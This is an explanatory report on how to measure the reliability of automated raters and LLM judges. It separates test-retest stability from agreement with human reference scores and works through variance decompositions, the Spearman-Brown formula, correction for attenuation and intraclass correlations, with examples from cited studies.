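# Test-Retest Stability and Agreement Between Methods as Reliability Criteria for Automated Raters

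## What it means to call a rater reliable

An automated rater is a program that assigns scores or labels to texts. Most today are large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and models used this way are called LLM judges. Educational software uses automated raters to grade essays, and AI developers use them to grade the answers of other models, because they are faster and cheaper than people. Whether anyone should depend on the scores is a question of reliability, a word measurement specialists have used for at least two properties: how well a rater repeats its own scores, and how well its scores match those from a different method, usually a panel of human readers.

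Suppose a language model scores a student essay three times on a scale from 0 to 100, with the same instructions each time, and returns 72, 72 and 71. A panel of teachers reads the same essay, and their scores average 50. Based on the three runs, the model would probably give about the same score again, but its score does not match the panel's. A hundred more runs would give a more precise estimate of the model's average, somewhere near 72, but would not bring it closer to 50.

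In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), up to 12 language models scored each of 2,377 Portuguese and English essays at least three times. All the essays also had human scores. Averaging a model's repeated scores made them steadier but not more accurate.

### Scores, true parts and errors

The simplest rating scales are Likert items, questions with a short ordered set of answers, such as five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives an example with a similar scale, in which five readers rated newspaper articles about an election by how each one portrayed the challenger, from 0 (a sure loser) to 3 (a likely winner). The numbers put the answers in order, but the step from 0 to 1 may not be as large as the step from 2 to 3. LLM judges also use finer scales, such as 0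 to 100.

A common way to compare two sets of scores for the same texts is correlation, a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 when the two sets rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 when they have no linear relation. If a model gave every essay exactly 22 points more than the panel did, a constant difference called a bias, the correlation would be 1 even though no essay received the same score from both. For this reason, *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of earlier studies, treats correlations as measures of association rather than of agreement.

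Most of the theory starts from a single equation:

X = T + E

X is the score that the rater gives on one occasion. T, the true part, is the average score that the rater would give the same text over endless repetitions, and E, the error, is whatever remains on this occasion. Now consider many texts. If the errors have nothing to do with the true parts, the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) is the sum of two variances, and reliability is the share that comes from the true parts:

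reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = 1 − Var(E) / Var(X)

Nobody can observe T directly, but two runs over the same texts are enough to estimate the ratio. Both runs contain the same T, and each adds its own error. If those errors are independent and equally large, the covariance of the two runs is Var(T), so their correlation equals the reliability. Suppose T has a standard deviation of 12 points across essays and the errors have a standard deviation of 4 points. The variances are then 144 and 16, and the reliability is 144/160, or 0.90.

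A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and normally draws one at random, so the same essay can get a 72 on one run and a 71 on the next. Scores can vary even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the load on the server changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how the resulting tiny differences can flip a near-tie between two tokens.

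The word "true" in this model misleads even experts. Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues (2010), in *The COSMIN study reached international consensus on taxonomy, terminology, and definitions*, asked specialists in health measurement to vote on a definition of reliability as the proportion of variance due to "true" differences between patients. Only 56% accepted it. After the organisers added a note that "true" means the average over infinitely many repetitions, and so refers to a score's consistency rather than its accuracy, 70% accepted it. In the essay example, the model's true score is about 72 whatever the teachers think. T can therefore include both a part that the panel would recognise and a part peculiar to the model (its method variance), and the equation does not separate them.

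### Three classic accounts

Testers in the 1940s had several ways to estimate the reliability ratio and argued over which was correct. Cronbach (1947), in *Test "Reliability"*, replied that the procedures rest on different assumptions and estimate different quantities, so their coefficients "are not estimates of each other".

Cronbach, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, split the variance of test scores more finely than the basic model does:

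total variance = general + group + specific + residual

In a psychology exam, the general factor might include knowledge of the subject, reading ability and motivation. Mathematical skill might be a group factor, meaning one that affects several questions but not all. Specific variance comes from knowledge that only one question requires, and residual variance comes from guessing and lapses of attention. Suppose one question concerns an obscure experiment that a few students happen to have read about. If those students sit the same exam again, they have the same advantage, and it counts as true variance. If they instead sit an equivalent exam with different questions on the same topics, they lose the advantage, and it counts as error.

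Retesting with the same exam gives what Cronbach called the coefficient of stability. Comparing two equivalent exams at the same moment gives the coefficient of equivalence, which testers usually estimate by splitting one exam into matched halves. Imagine that general and group factors supply 60% of the variance, specific knowledge 25% and residual error 15%, and that nothing about the students changes between sittings. The coefficient of stability is then 0.85 and the coefficient of equivalence 0.60, for the same exam and the same students. Changes in the students over time work the other way, since they count as error only when time passes between the two measurements. Cronbach therefore ended up with four coefficients:

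| Coefficient | What it compares | Changes over time | Content specific to one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | The same test on two occasions | Error | True variance |
| Equivalence | Two equivalent tests at one moment | True variance | Error |
| Stability and equivalence | Two equivalent tests on two occasions | Error | Error |
| Hypothetical self-correlation | The same test twice at one moment, which nobody can arrange | True variance | True variance |

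Cronbach thought none of the four was the "right" one. He advised test authors to report stability and equivalence separately and to state the time interval behind any stability figure.

Cronbach also discussed essay marking, where the observer is a source of error. Comparing several judgments by one marker reveals only that marker's variable errors. Comparing judgments by several markers also brings in each marker's constant error, such as habitual severity. Both designs test the instrument together with the people using it, and Cronbach saw no way to study it apart from them.

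*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) adapts the scheme to automated raters by treating the text as the student, the scoring rubric as the test, and the model as the marker. If a model favours long sentences, it will do so on every run, which raises the correlation between runs. When the model is compared with a marker without that preference, the same variance counts as error. The analogy is limited because equivalent tests share their general and group factors by design, whereas nobody builds a language model and a panel of teachers to be equivalent. Agreement with a panel is therefore a harder test than Cronbach's coefficient of equivalence.

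Automated raters are in one respect easier to study than people, because an essay does not change between ratings and a model that starts each run afresh has no memory of its last score. Cronbach compared the psychologist with the physicist, who can assume that a rod keeps its length between measurements and that one reading does not influence the next. Psychologists cannot assume the same of people, who change and remember earlier tests. An automated rater can still change when a company updates it. In Sunkavalli's study, moving to a newer version of a model shifted scores by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000, so Cronbach's advice about stating the interval between measurements also applies to automated raters.

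Zhu shows that one of these coefficients can mislead anyone who uses it without checking what it compares. The Kuder-Richardson formula 20 (KR-20) estimates equivalence from a single sitting, using the correlations among yes-or-no questions. Zhu had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists, and computed KR-20 on the 180 answers that yielded usable verdicts. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, which Zhu knew because he had constructed the answers. A scorer that made no errors would thus have had about the same mediocre KR-20 as the model, because the coefficient depends heavily on the answers and the checklist. In simulations that held the scorer's error rate at 4.72%, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied in quality. Cronbach had remarked that one can discuss the reliability of a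 test only in relation to a particular sample of persons, and a rater's reliability can likewise be discussed only in relation to a particular sample of texts.

All of Cronbach's coefficients are kinds of reliability. Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers intend it to measure. It remained separate from reliability until Campbell and Fiske (1959) put the two on one scale in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They described reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by maximally similar methods, and validity as agreement between two attempts by maximally different methods. Methods can be more or less similar, so reliability and validity are regions on a continuum. An immediate retest lies at the reliability end. A comparison of two halves of a test lies slightly further along, because the questions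 differ, and a comparison of dissimilar subtests lies further still, though Campbell and Fiske would probably have called that reliability too.

They cared about the distance between methods because every test is what they called a trait-method unit. Its scores vary systematically with both the trait and the procedure, which could equally serve to measure something else. Two similar methods share features of procedure, which raise the correlation between them whether or not either measures the trait. In one of their examples, peer ratings of schoolchildren from the 1930s had reliabilities between 0.74 and 0.89 for courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. When the researchers measured the same four traits with a word-association test, the two measures of each trait correlated at 0.16 or less. The word-association test's low reliabilities, 0.28 to 0.42, explain part of this result, but noise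 on that scale cannot account for correlations so low.

Common checks on LLM judges fall along this continuum. Running the same model again with the same instructions belongs at the reliability end. Rewording the instructions is a step away from that end, switching to another company's model is a further step, and using a panel of human readers is further still. It is hard to know in advance how different two language models are. If they learned from similar text and make similar mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

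Krippendorff's account comes from content analysis, in which trained coders sort texts into categories under written instructions. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-coding program, Krippendorff distinguishes three measures of reliability by the sources of error each detects. Stability is a coder's ability to code the same documents the same way again. Replicability is the ability of different coders, working independently from the same instructions, to produce the same data. Accuracy is correspondence with a trusted standard.

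Krippendorff ranks evidence of accuracy above evidence of replicability, and replicability above stability, because each test detects errors that the one below it misses. A test of stability detects only inconsistency within individual coders. A test of replicability also detects disagreements between coders, whether they come from ambiguous instructions or one person's prejudices. A test of accuracy detects all of these as well as systematic biases, including any that the coders share. Yet Krippendorff recommends replicability in practice, because trusted standards are rare and a researcher who had one for every document would not need coders. For replicability to be a suitable measure, the coders must work alone and be ordinary enough for others to replace them. If a researcher recruits close acquaintances or lets coders settle doubtful cases by discussion, agreement will be higher but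 will no longer indicate whether anyone else could reproduce the data.

A comparison between a language model and a human panel has no obvious place in this ranking. If the panel counts as another coder using the same rubric, the comparison tests replicability, although a model and a panel are hardly interchangeable in the way Krippendorff requires. If the panel is the standard, the comparison tests accuracy, but the panel's members may disagree among themselves, which would make it a weaker standard. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* accepts human scores as a reference point only with that reservation.

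### The dispute over names

Some researchers who study LLM judges treat agreement between methods as a kind of reliability, while others treat it as validity. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 short texts three times each and compared the results with the average scores of nine people. One model, LLaMA-3-8B, gave exactly the same score on all three runs for 97.3% of the texts, but its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the human averages. Tiwari considers this model consistent but does not consider its reliability established. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, start from the principle that an instrument can be reliable without being valid. In their terms, the same model would be reliable but of doubtful validity.

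There is good reason to use "reliability" narrowly, to mean only consistency. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of LLM judges, assigns random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. The two need different remedies, since averaging over repeated runs reduces random error but not systematic error. Sunkavalli follows this usage in advising graders to use repeated runs for stability and calibration against human scores for validity. A more practical reason is that researchers can check consistency before they collect any human scores. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) follows this order, comparing a model with people only after the model has passed tests of its own consistency.

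Defenders of the broad usage can appeal to the ordinary meaning of the word. Krippendorff opens his account by defining reliability as the ability to rely on something, and a school cannot rely on a wrong grade just because the program would give the same grade tomorrow. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) makes accuracy against labels one of four components of a judge's reliability, though it calls that component "judgment validity". Statisticians also speak of inter-method reliability, alongside test-retest and inter-rater reliability.

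The COSMIN study, the source of the vote on "true" differences, was the most systematic attempt to settle the vocabulary. Mokkink and colleagues had found researchers using words such as "reproducibility", "repeatability", "agreement", "precision", "consistency" and "stability" for the single property of reliability. They put the terms to 43 specialists over four rounds of questionnaires. In the first round, "reliability" and "reproducibility" tied at 37% each. In the second, "reproducibility" led by 55% to 32%, and one panel member had objected that "reliability" seems to imply validity. The organisers still proposed "reliability", for consistency with the rest of their scheme, and 88% accepted it in the third round. The final scheme puts repeated measurement and comparison between raters under reliability, and comparison with other instruments or a gold standard under validity.

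That division works well for questionnaires and clinicians, but a language model fits both sides of it. A model that applies a rubric to an essay resembles another rater, which would make its agreement with people inter-rater reliability. It also resembles a new instrument, which researchers must validate against an established one. The second description seems to fit better, because a model may reach its scores quite differently from a teacher, and Campbell and Fiske reserved the word "validity" for agreement between methods that differ that much. But they placed reliability and validity on a continuum, and people can reasonably divide it in different places. Even people who use "reliability" in the narrow sense differ in how much they hold fixed, and some require more than consistency on an identical rerun. Chen and colleagues count a judge as reliable if its verdict stays the same after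 edits that don't change the quality of a text, and *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* requires consistency across different prompts.

To avoid the dispute, the rest of this report uses "stability" to mean how closely a rater's scores for the same texts match when the same procedure is run again. "Agreement" means how closely the scores from two different methods match on the same texts. The method a rater is compared with is the "reference method", which is most often the averaged scores of several people. "Reliability" is used only as the general term for both stability and agreement, or as part of an established name. A reference method may be wrong, so high agreement with it does not by itself prove accuracy.

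## How a rater can pass one test and fail the other

A stability test counts the part of T that a panel would recognise and the part peculiar to the rater equally. If we separate the two parts, we can calculate how far stability and agreement can differ, and how much repeated runs can help.

### Three parts of the variance

When a rater scores many essays, the variance of its scores has three parts:

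total = shared variance + method variance + run error

Shared variance comes from score differences that the rater and the reference method have in common, such as when the model and the teachers all give higher scores to well-argued essays. Method variance comes from differences that one method reproduces every time and the other does not share, such as extra points for long sentences. Run error is the part of a score that changes from one repetition to the next. The three variances add up to the total only if the parts are uncorrelated, which the formulas below assume.

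Consider two automated raters, A and B, and a panel of teachers whose averaged scores are the reference. Each has a total variance of 100, so its scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| | Shared variance | Method variance | Run error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 40 | 55 | 5 |
| Rater B | 60 | 5 | 35 |
| Reference | 80 | 10 | 10 |

Rater A's scores hardly change between runs, but more than half of their variance comes from preferences the teachers don't share. Rater B mostly rewards what the teachers reward, but its scores vary a lot between runs. The panel's run error is the part of its scores that would change if the same teachers read the same essays afresh.

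Shared and method variance together make up Var(T), so the correlation between two runs of one rater is

stability = (shared + method) / total

Test-retest stability is 0.95 for A and 0.65 for B, so a school that looked only at repeated runs would choose A. It would still choose A if A's split were 5 shared and 90 method, because the formula uses only the sum of the two.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions in 50 trials. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance, and differences between trials accounted for the other 44.7%. The paper attributes the 55.3% to genuine differences in the quality of the answers, but that figure combines shared variance and method variance. More trials could not show how much of it would be shared with another method.

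Repeated errors can raise a coefficient of consistency. Zhu added random errors to the correct verdicts on his short science answers, at the same rates as the model's errors, and KR-20 averaged 0.470. With the model's actual errors, which clustered on particular questions and answers, KR-20 was 0.522, almost the same as with no errors. KR-20 measures consistency across the lines of a checklist rather than across runs, but in both cases a recurring error looks like a real difference between texts.

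### From shared variance to agreement

To derive agreement, write the rater's score as S + M + E and the reference's score as S′ + M′ + E′, for the shared part, the method part and the run error of each. S and S′ rise and fall in perfect step, though one may vary more than the other. No other part of the rater's score has any relation to the reference. The covariance of the two sets of scores is then the standard deviation of S times the standard deviation of S′, since every other term is zero. Dividing by the standard deviations of the full scores gives

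agreement = √(shared fraction of the rater) × √(shared fraction of the reference)

For A this is √0.40 × √0.80, or 0.57. For B it is √0.60 × √0.80, or 0.69, so B does better on agreement even though it did worse on stability.

Method variance raises stability because it is in the numerator of the stability formula. It lowers agreement because it adds to the rater's total variance but not to the shared variance. On a single run, it lowers agreement exactly as much as the same amount of run error would. If 30 of A's 55 points of method variance were run error instead, A's stability would drop from 0.95 to 0.65, but its agreement would still be 0.57.

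A low correlation also doesn't show which of the two methods is responsible. Suppose A had 80 points of shared variance and 15 of method variance, while the panel had 40 shared and 50 method. A's stability would still be 0.95, the panel's would still be 0.90, and their agreement would still be 0.57, but now most of the method variance would come from the teachers. Saris (2009), in *The MTMM approach to coping with measurement errors in survey research*, explains that two sets of scores generally do not contain enough information to estimate these components separately, so a study needs more methods or more traits. Even then, the components can be difficult to separate. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent extension of Campbell and Fiske's framework, lists ambiguous distinctions between trait and method among the obstacles.

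### Averaging repeated runs

Method variance and run error differ in what averaging does to them. The shared and method parts are the same on every run, so they survive in the average. Independent run errors partly cancel, and over k runs their variance falls to 1/k of what it was. Putting this into the formula for stability gives

stability of a k-run average = k × stability / (1 + (k − 1) × stability)

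where the stability on the right is that of a single run. This is the Spearman-Brown formula. According to Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in historical Perspective*, the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown apparently arrived at it independently, and they published it in adjacent articles of the same journal in 1910. They wanted to calculate the reliability of a whole test from its two halves. Runs of a model take the place of the halves here.

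With five runs, B's run error falls from 35 to 7 and its total variance from 100 to 72. Its stability rises to 65/72, or 0.90, and its agreement to √(60/72) × √0.80, or 0.82. A's run error falls from 5 to 1, which brings its stability to 0.99 but its agreement to only 0.58.

| | Stability, one run | Stability, five runs | Agreement, one run | Agreement, five runs | Agreement, unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
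| Rater A | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Rater B | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The last column follows from the fact that averaging runs can raise a rater's agreement to at most its single-run agreement divided by the square root of its single-run stability. The gain is at most 24% for B and less than 3% for A. A school can therefore tell from stability alone whether extra runs are worth paying for, but not whether the scores are any good.

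Scoring more essays cannot replace scoring the same essays again, because a larger sample does not lessen the effect of measurement error on a correlation, as Yule pointed out in *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*. Scoring a thousand essays instead of a hundred would give a school a more precise estimate of B's agreement on one run, but that agreement would still be 0.69.

Averaging over different models, unlike averaging over repeated runs of one model, can reduce method variance as well as run error. If five models each had A's variances but unrelated preferences, averaging them would reduce method variance from 55 to 11 and run error from 5 to 1. Agreement with the panel would rise to 0.78, compared with 0.58 for five runs of A alone. The gain depends on the preferences being unrelated, which is doubtful for models that learned from similar text.

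### The ceiling on agreement

A rater's shared variance cannot be larger than its shared and method variance together. Its shared fraction is therefore at most its stability, and the same goes for the reference. Replacing both shared fractions with these upper limits gives a ceiling on agreement:

agreement ≤ √(stability of the rater × stability of the reference)

The panel's stability is 0.90, so the ceiling is 0.92 for A and 0.76 for B. B's agreement of 0.69 is close to its ceiling, so run error is its main problem. A's agreement of 0.57 is far below its ceiling because of method variance.

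The ceiling holds only if the two methods' run errors are independent. This is plausible when a model and a panel of teachers work separately, because the model's random sampling is unrelated to changes in the teachers' attention. But if the teachers see the model's scores before giving their own, the model's random errors can influence their scores, and the correlation can rise above the ceiling.

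A rater's agreement can be higher than its stability. B's agreement is 0.69, for example, and its stability is 0.65. For a more extreme case, take a rater with 50 points of shared variance, 50 of run error and no method variance, and compare it with a reference that has neither run error nor method variance. The rater's stability is 0.50, and its agreement is √0.50, or 0.71. Agreement is higher because a retest compares two noisy scores, while a comparison with a perfect reference involves the noise of only one run. Revelle and Condon (2014), in *Reliability*, state the general rule that a test cannot correlate with anything more closely than it correlates with its own true score, and that this correlation is the square root of the test's reliability.

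For the same reason, a model can correlate more highly with either of two people than they correlate with each other. In one of the English essay sets in Sunkavalli's study, two trained readers' scores correlated at 0.62, and the best model's scores correlated at 0.69 with those of one reader. If the readers were equally good and had no preferences in common, the shared fraction would be 0.62 for each reader and would have to be about 0.77 for the model. A model can reach that figure by scoring less erratically than a single reader, even if its criteria for a good essay are no better.

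### The correction for attenuation

Dividing the observed agreement by its ceiling gives an estimate of what it would be without run error:

corrected agreement = agreement / √(stability of the rater × stability of the reference)

For A the result is 0.57/0.92, or 0.61, and for B it is 0.69/0.76, or 0.91. Statisticians call this the correction for attenuation, because random error weakens a correlation. The corrected figure is what the agreement formula gives with run error removed from both totals. B's corrected figure is higher than the 0.86 B could reach with unlimited runs, because the correction also removes the panel's run error.

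Spearman introduced the correction in 1904 and used it to challenge Karl Pearson, who had found that brothers resembled each other about as closely in mental traits as in physical ones. Revelle and Condon report that both correlations were 0.52, and that correcting the mental one for unreliable measurement raised it to 0.81. Traub quotes Pearson's reply that the formula was "clearly wrong" because it sometimes produced correlations above 1. Brown later objected that errors of measurement are not really random and can be correlated.

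Spearman answered both critics in 1910. He wrote that sampling error could produce values above 1, and that investigators should set them to 1. If errors were correlated, as when someone is ill on the day of both tests, he said the investigator needed a better experiment. Values above 1 arise easily with automated raters. If a small sample of essays put B's stability at 0.50 instead of 0.65, its corrected agreement would be 1.03. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* also recommends setting such values to 1.

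A corrected correlation can indicate whether a low correlation is due to measurement error or to a real difference between the methods. In Tiwari's study, the nine human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, and one of the two models almost always repeated its own scores exactly. Neither side had much random error to correct for, so that model's low correlation with the human averages must reflect a real difference in how the model and the people scored the texts. But a corrected correlation does not describe the scores that anyone will receive. Students graded by one run of B get scores that correlate at 0.69 with the panel's, whatever the corrected figure. Schumacker summarises cautions by the psychologist Paul Muchinsky, including that the correction does not make the measures any better and cannot replace precise measurement.

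The result also depends on which reliability coefficient goes into the formula. Cronbach warned that his four coefficients are not interchangeable. If the school measured the panel's reliability by recruiting a second panel instead of asking the same teachers to reread the essays, preferences peculiar to the first panel would count as error. If all 10 points of the panel's method variance came from such preferences, its reliability would be 0.80 rather than 0.90, and the corrected agreement would rise to 0.65 for A and 0.96 for B, although no score had changed.

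For self-report questionnaires, Le, Schmidt and Putka propose a single coefficient that covers all the major sources of measurement error. A researcher studying how two psychological traits are related has good reason to remove as much error as possible. Someone evaluating an automated rater has to be more careful, because the method variance may be what they want to measure. If all method variance counted as error on both sides, the divisor for A would be √(0.40 × 0.80), which equals A's observed agreement, so the corrected value would be 1. It would also be 1 for B and for any other rater that shared anything with the panel.

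### Bias

A constant bias changes none of these coefficients, but it can greatly widen the gap between a rater's scores and the panel's. The average squared difference between two sets of scores is the square of the bias plus the variance of the differences. For B, that variance is 100 + 100 − 2 × 69.3, or about 61. B's typical difference from the panel, the square root of the average squared difference, is therefore about 8 points with no bias and more than 21 points with a bias of 20.

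Two of Sunkavalli's models had very different biases but correlated about equally with human scores. On Portuguese essays scored from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below it, while their correlations were 0.50 and 0.53. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), LLM judges systematically gave higher scores than people did. The paper's statistical model therefore has separate terms for each rater's bias, rater-specific patterns, and random error.

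A constant bias is easy to estimate and subtract, but the rest of the disagreement remains. When Sunkavalli estimated each model's bias from 100 human-scored essays and subtracted it, the typical error fell only from 191 to 160 points.

The gap between a model's scores and a panel's can also vary with the quality of the essay. Sunkavalli's models scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human scores on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. The models seem to have compressed their scores towards the middle, which a correlation would not reveal if the compression was even. But some of this pattern would appear without any compression, because a very high human score is probably partly due to chance, so any new score for the same essay is likely to be lower.

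To separate the two effects, Sunkavalli used the English essays, which had two human scores each. He sorted them by one reader's score and compared the models with the other reader, whose errors had not affected the sorting. The squeeze remained in two of the four essay sets, was absent from another, and was mostly reversed in the last. The Portuguese figures are therefore probably exaggerated, and a squeeze found in one set of essays may not appear in another.

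### A narrow range of quality

The shared fraction depends on the texts as well as the rater. Suppose the school now uses A and B on essays from a single advanced class, where quality varies only half as much as before. Half the standard deviation means a quarter of the variance, so shared variance falls from 40 to 10 for A, from 60 to 15 for B and from 80 to 20 for the panel. If everything else stays the same, the coefficients become:

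| | Stability, all essays | Stability, one class | Agreement, all essays | Agreement, one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Rater B | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

Both coefficients fall for both raters, although neither rater has become worse at judging essays. A's stability hardly changes, because its preferences still produce large, repeatable differences between essays. Someone who checked only A's stability would not see that its agreement had fallen by more than half. Correcting for attenuation does not restore the lost agreement, because it removes only run error. In the single class, corrected agreement falls from 0.61 to 0.32 for A and from 0.91 to 0.71 for B.

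A fixed pass mark for reliability is therefore hard to defend unless the set of texts is also fixed. Zhu makes this objection to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, which interprets a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to judge. The same model could pass on a more varied set of texts.

Researchers sometimes widen the range of scores on purpose. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and LLM judges rated how guarded the answers of 25 language models were. Across models, the correlation between the average human and LLM ratings was 0.63 when the LLM averages covered all 2,500 answers and 0.78 when they covered only the 300 answers that people had also rated. The researchers had selected those 300 from the low, middle and high thirds of the LLM scores.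 The paper warns that this selection raises agreement, although some of the increase may come from comparing ratings of the same answers.

### Errors that two methods share

Shared variance is by definition whatever the two methods have in common, whether or not it reflects good writing. Suppose that the 40 and 80 points of shared variance in the example do reflect writing quality, but that A and the teachers also give extra credit for length. Length accounts for 10 of A's 55 points of method variance and all 10 of the panel's. Agreement then gains a second term, √0.10 × √0.10, which raises it from 0.57 to 0.67. Saris derives an equation of this form for surveys, where asking two questions with the same answer scale can add a spurious correlation between the answers. The correction for attenuation scales up the spurious part along with the rest.

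Campbell and Fiske cite an early example from the psychologist E. L. Thorndike, who noticed in 1920 that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices. Thorndike thought this was unreasonably high and attributed it to a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression affects every rating.

The danger is greatest when the reference is another language model. Two models that each have A's variances agree with each other at 0.40 if their preferences have nothing in common and at 0.95 if their preferences are identical. Even in the second case, each agrees with the teachers at only 0.57.

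Sunkavalli's data suggest that real models fall between these extremes. Excluding constant biases, the variance of the Portuguese scores consisted of 14,552 points shared by the 12 models, 3,716 specific to individual models, and 1,877 from error between runs. For averages of three runs, these figures imply a typical correlation of about 0.77 between two models. The models' correlations with the human scores were lower, between 0.47 and 0.56.

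Noise in the human scores could explain part of the difference, but the corpus has only one human score per essay, so nobody can measure that noise directly. For noise to explain all of the difference, only about 35% of the variance in the human scores could be shared with the models. That seems low, since the trained readers of the English essays correlated with one another at 0.62 to 0.77. The models probably share some preferences that the human graders don't have.

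## Measuring stability over repeated trials

A stability test is the cheapest check on a rater because it requires no human scores. The main difficulty is deciding what to keep the same between runs. A language model's score depends on random sampling, the servers that run the model, the wording of the prompt (the model's instructions) and the model version.

### Setting up the trials

The texts should cover the range of quality that the rater will score in practice. A narrow range lowers the coefficients, as the advanced class showed, and a sample of only excellent and terrible texts would raise them. The researcher then fixes the prompt, the scale and the model's settings, and decides in advance how to treat replies without a usable score.

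Each scoring needs a fresh session, because a model that can see its earlier scores in the conversation may repeat them. Some software also stores replies and returns the stored one when it receives the same request again. The scores then match perfectly, although the model has scored each text only once.

What the comparison tests depends on what changes between runs:

| What changes between runs | What the comparison tests |
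|---|---|
| Only the random sampling | Run error at the chosen settings |
| The servers and their workload | Whether the service returns the same score for the same request |
| The wording of the prompt | Whether scores depend on phrasing |
| The version of the model | Whether old and new scores are comparable |

Rewording the prompt or switching versions of the rater changes the procedure, so comparing scores across these changes measures more than stability in the narrow sense. These comparisons still matter because a failing grade affects a student the same way whichever wording or version produced it.

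### Three statistics from one table

Suppose a model scores six texts three times on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Text | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Exact consistency is the share of texts that get the same score on every run. Here it is four out of six, or 67%. It is easy to understand, but it treats a change from 7 to 8 the same as a change from 7 to 2. It also tends to fall as runs are added, because each run is another chance for a score to differ.

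The average variance in the last column is 0.33. Its square root, the within-text standard deviation, is 0.58 points, which is roughly how far a single score lies from the model's average for that text. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* the standard deviation was about 0.60 on a 10-point scale. The two answers to each question differed in average score by only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, so a single pair of scores was weak evidence of which answer the model rated higher on average.

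The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of score variance that comes from repeatable differences between texts. The six means have a variance of 4.4, but a little of that is run error, since averaging three runs leaves a third of the error variance, or 0.11. Subtracting it gives 4.29, and

ICC = 4.29 / (4.29 + 0.33) = 0.93

This estimates the reliability ratio for a single run and, like that ratio, does not separate shared variance from method variance.

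A rater that gives every text a 7 has an exact consistency of 100% and a within-text standard deviation of 0. It beats the model on both statistics, yet it cannot distinguish between texts. Its ICC is undefined because the calculation divides zero by zero. If one of its eighteen scores were an 8 instead, its exact consistency would still be 83%, but its ICC would be exactly 0.

A stability study therefore needs both the ICC, to detect a rater that makes no distinctions between texts, and the within-text standard deviation, to estimate how many points a student's grade might move.

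### Forms of the intraclass correlation

The calculation above gives the one-way ICC, which treats the three runs of a text as interchangeable. Many studies use two-way forms, which also estimate how much the runs differ overall. ICC(2,1) counts these differences as error, and ICC(3,1) ignores them. The 1 in both names means the coefficient describes a single run, and a k in its place means it describes the average of k runs.

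For the scores in the table, ICC(2,1) is 0.93 and ICC(3,1) is 0.91, so the choice between them hardly matters. But if a company updated the model before the third run and every score in that run dropped by 2 points, ICC(2,1) would fall to 0.72, while ICC(3,1) would stay at 0.91. A researcher who wants to detect changes over time should therefore avoid ICC(3,1).

del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, used ICC(2,1) to check a judge of space-mission plans. The plans were attempts at GTOC 12, a competition in which teams design routes for ships that mine asteroids. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked each plan against 26 yes-or-no criteria. It scored 20 plans by GPT-5 five times each at default settings, and the ICC was 0.748 for one run and 0.937 for the average of five.

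The second figure exactly matches the Spearman-Brown prediction from the first because both coefficients come from the same variances and are algebraically linked, so the match does not confirm the formula. To test the prediction, del Campo and colleagues would have needed a second set of five runs to compare with the first.

The 95% confidence interval for a single run was wide, from 0.59 to 0.87. For a fixed number of scorings, a researcher can often narrow it by scoring more texts fewer times each. If the true ICC is 0.75, a common approximation gives a standard error of about 0.07 for 20 texts scored five times and 0.06 for 50 texts scored twice. Extra runs are more useful for finding texts whose scores vary from run to run.

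### Averages over many texts

Del Campo and colleagues scored each plan only once in their main study because they were comparing models by their average scores over 100 plans. Run errors average out across plans as they do across repeated runs, so the standard deviation of the error in a 100-plan average is a tenth of that for a single plan.

In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists, the judge's average scores barely changed between runs, although some of its scores for individual answers did. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. Only 86% to 90% of the answers got the same score on all five runs, but no model's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied by more than 0.0017 between runs.

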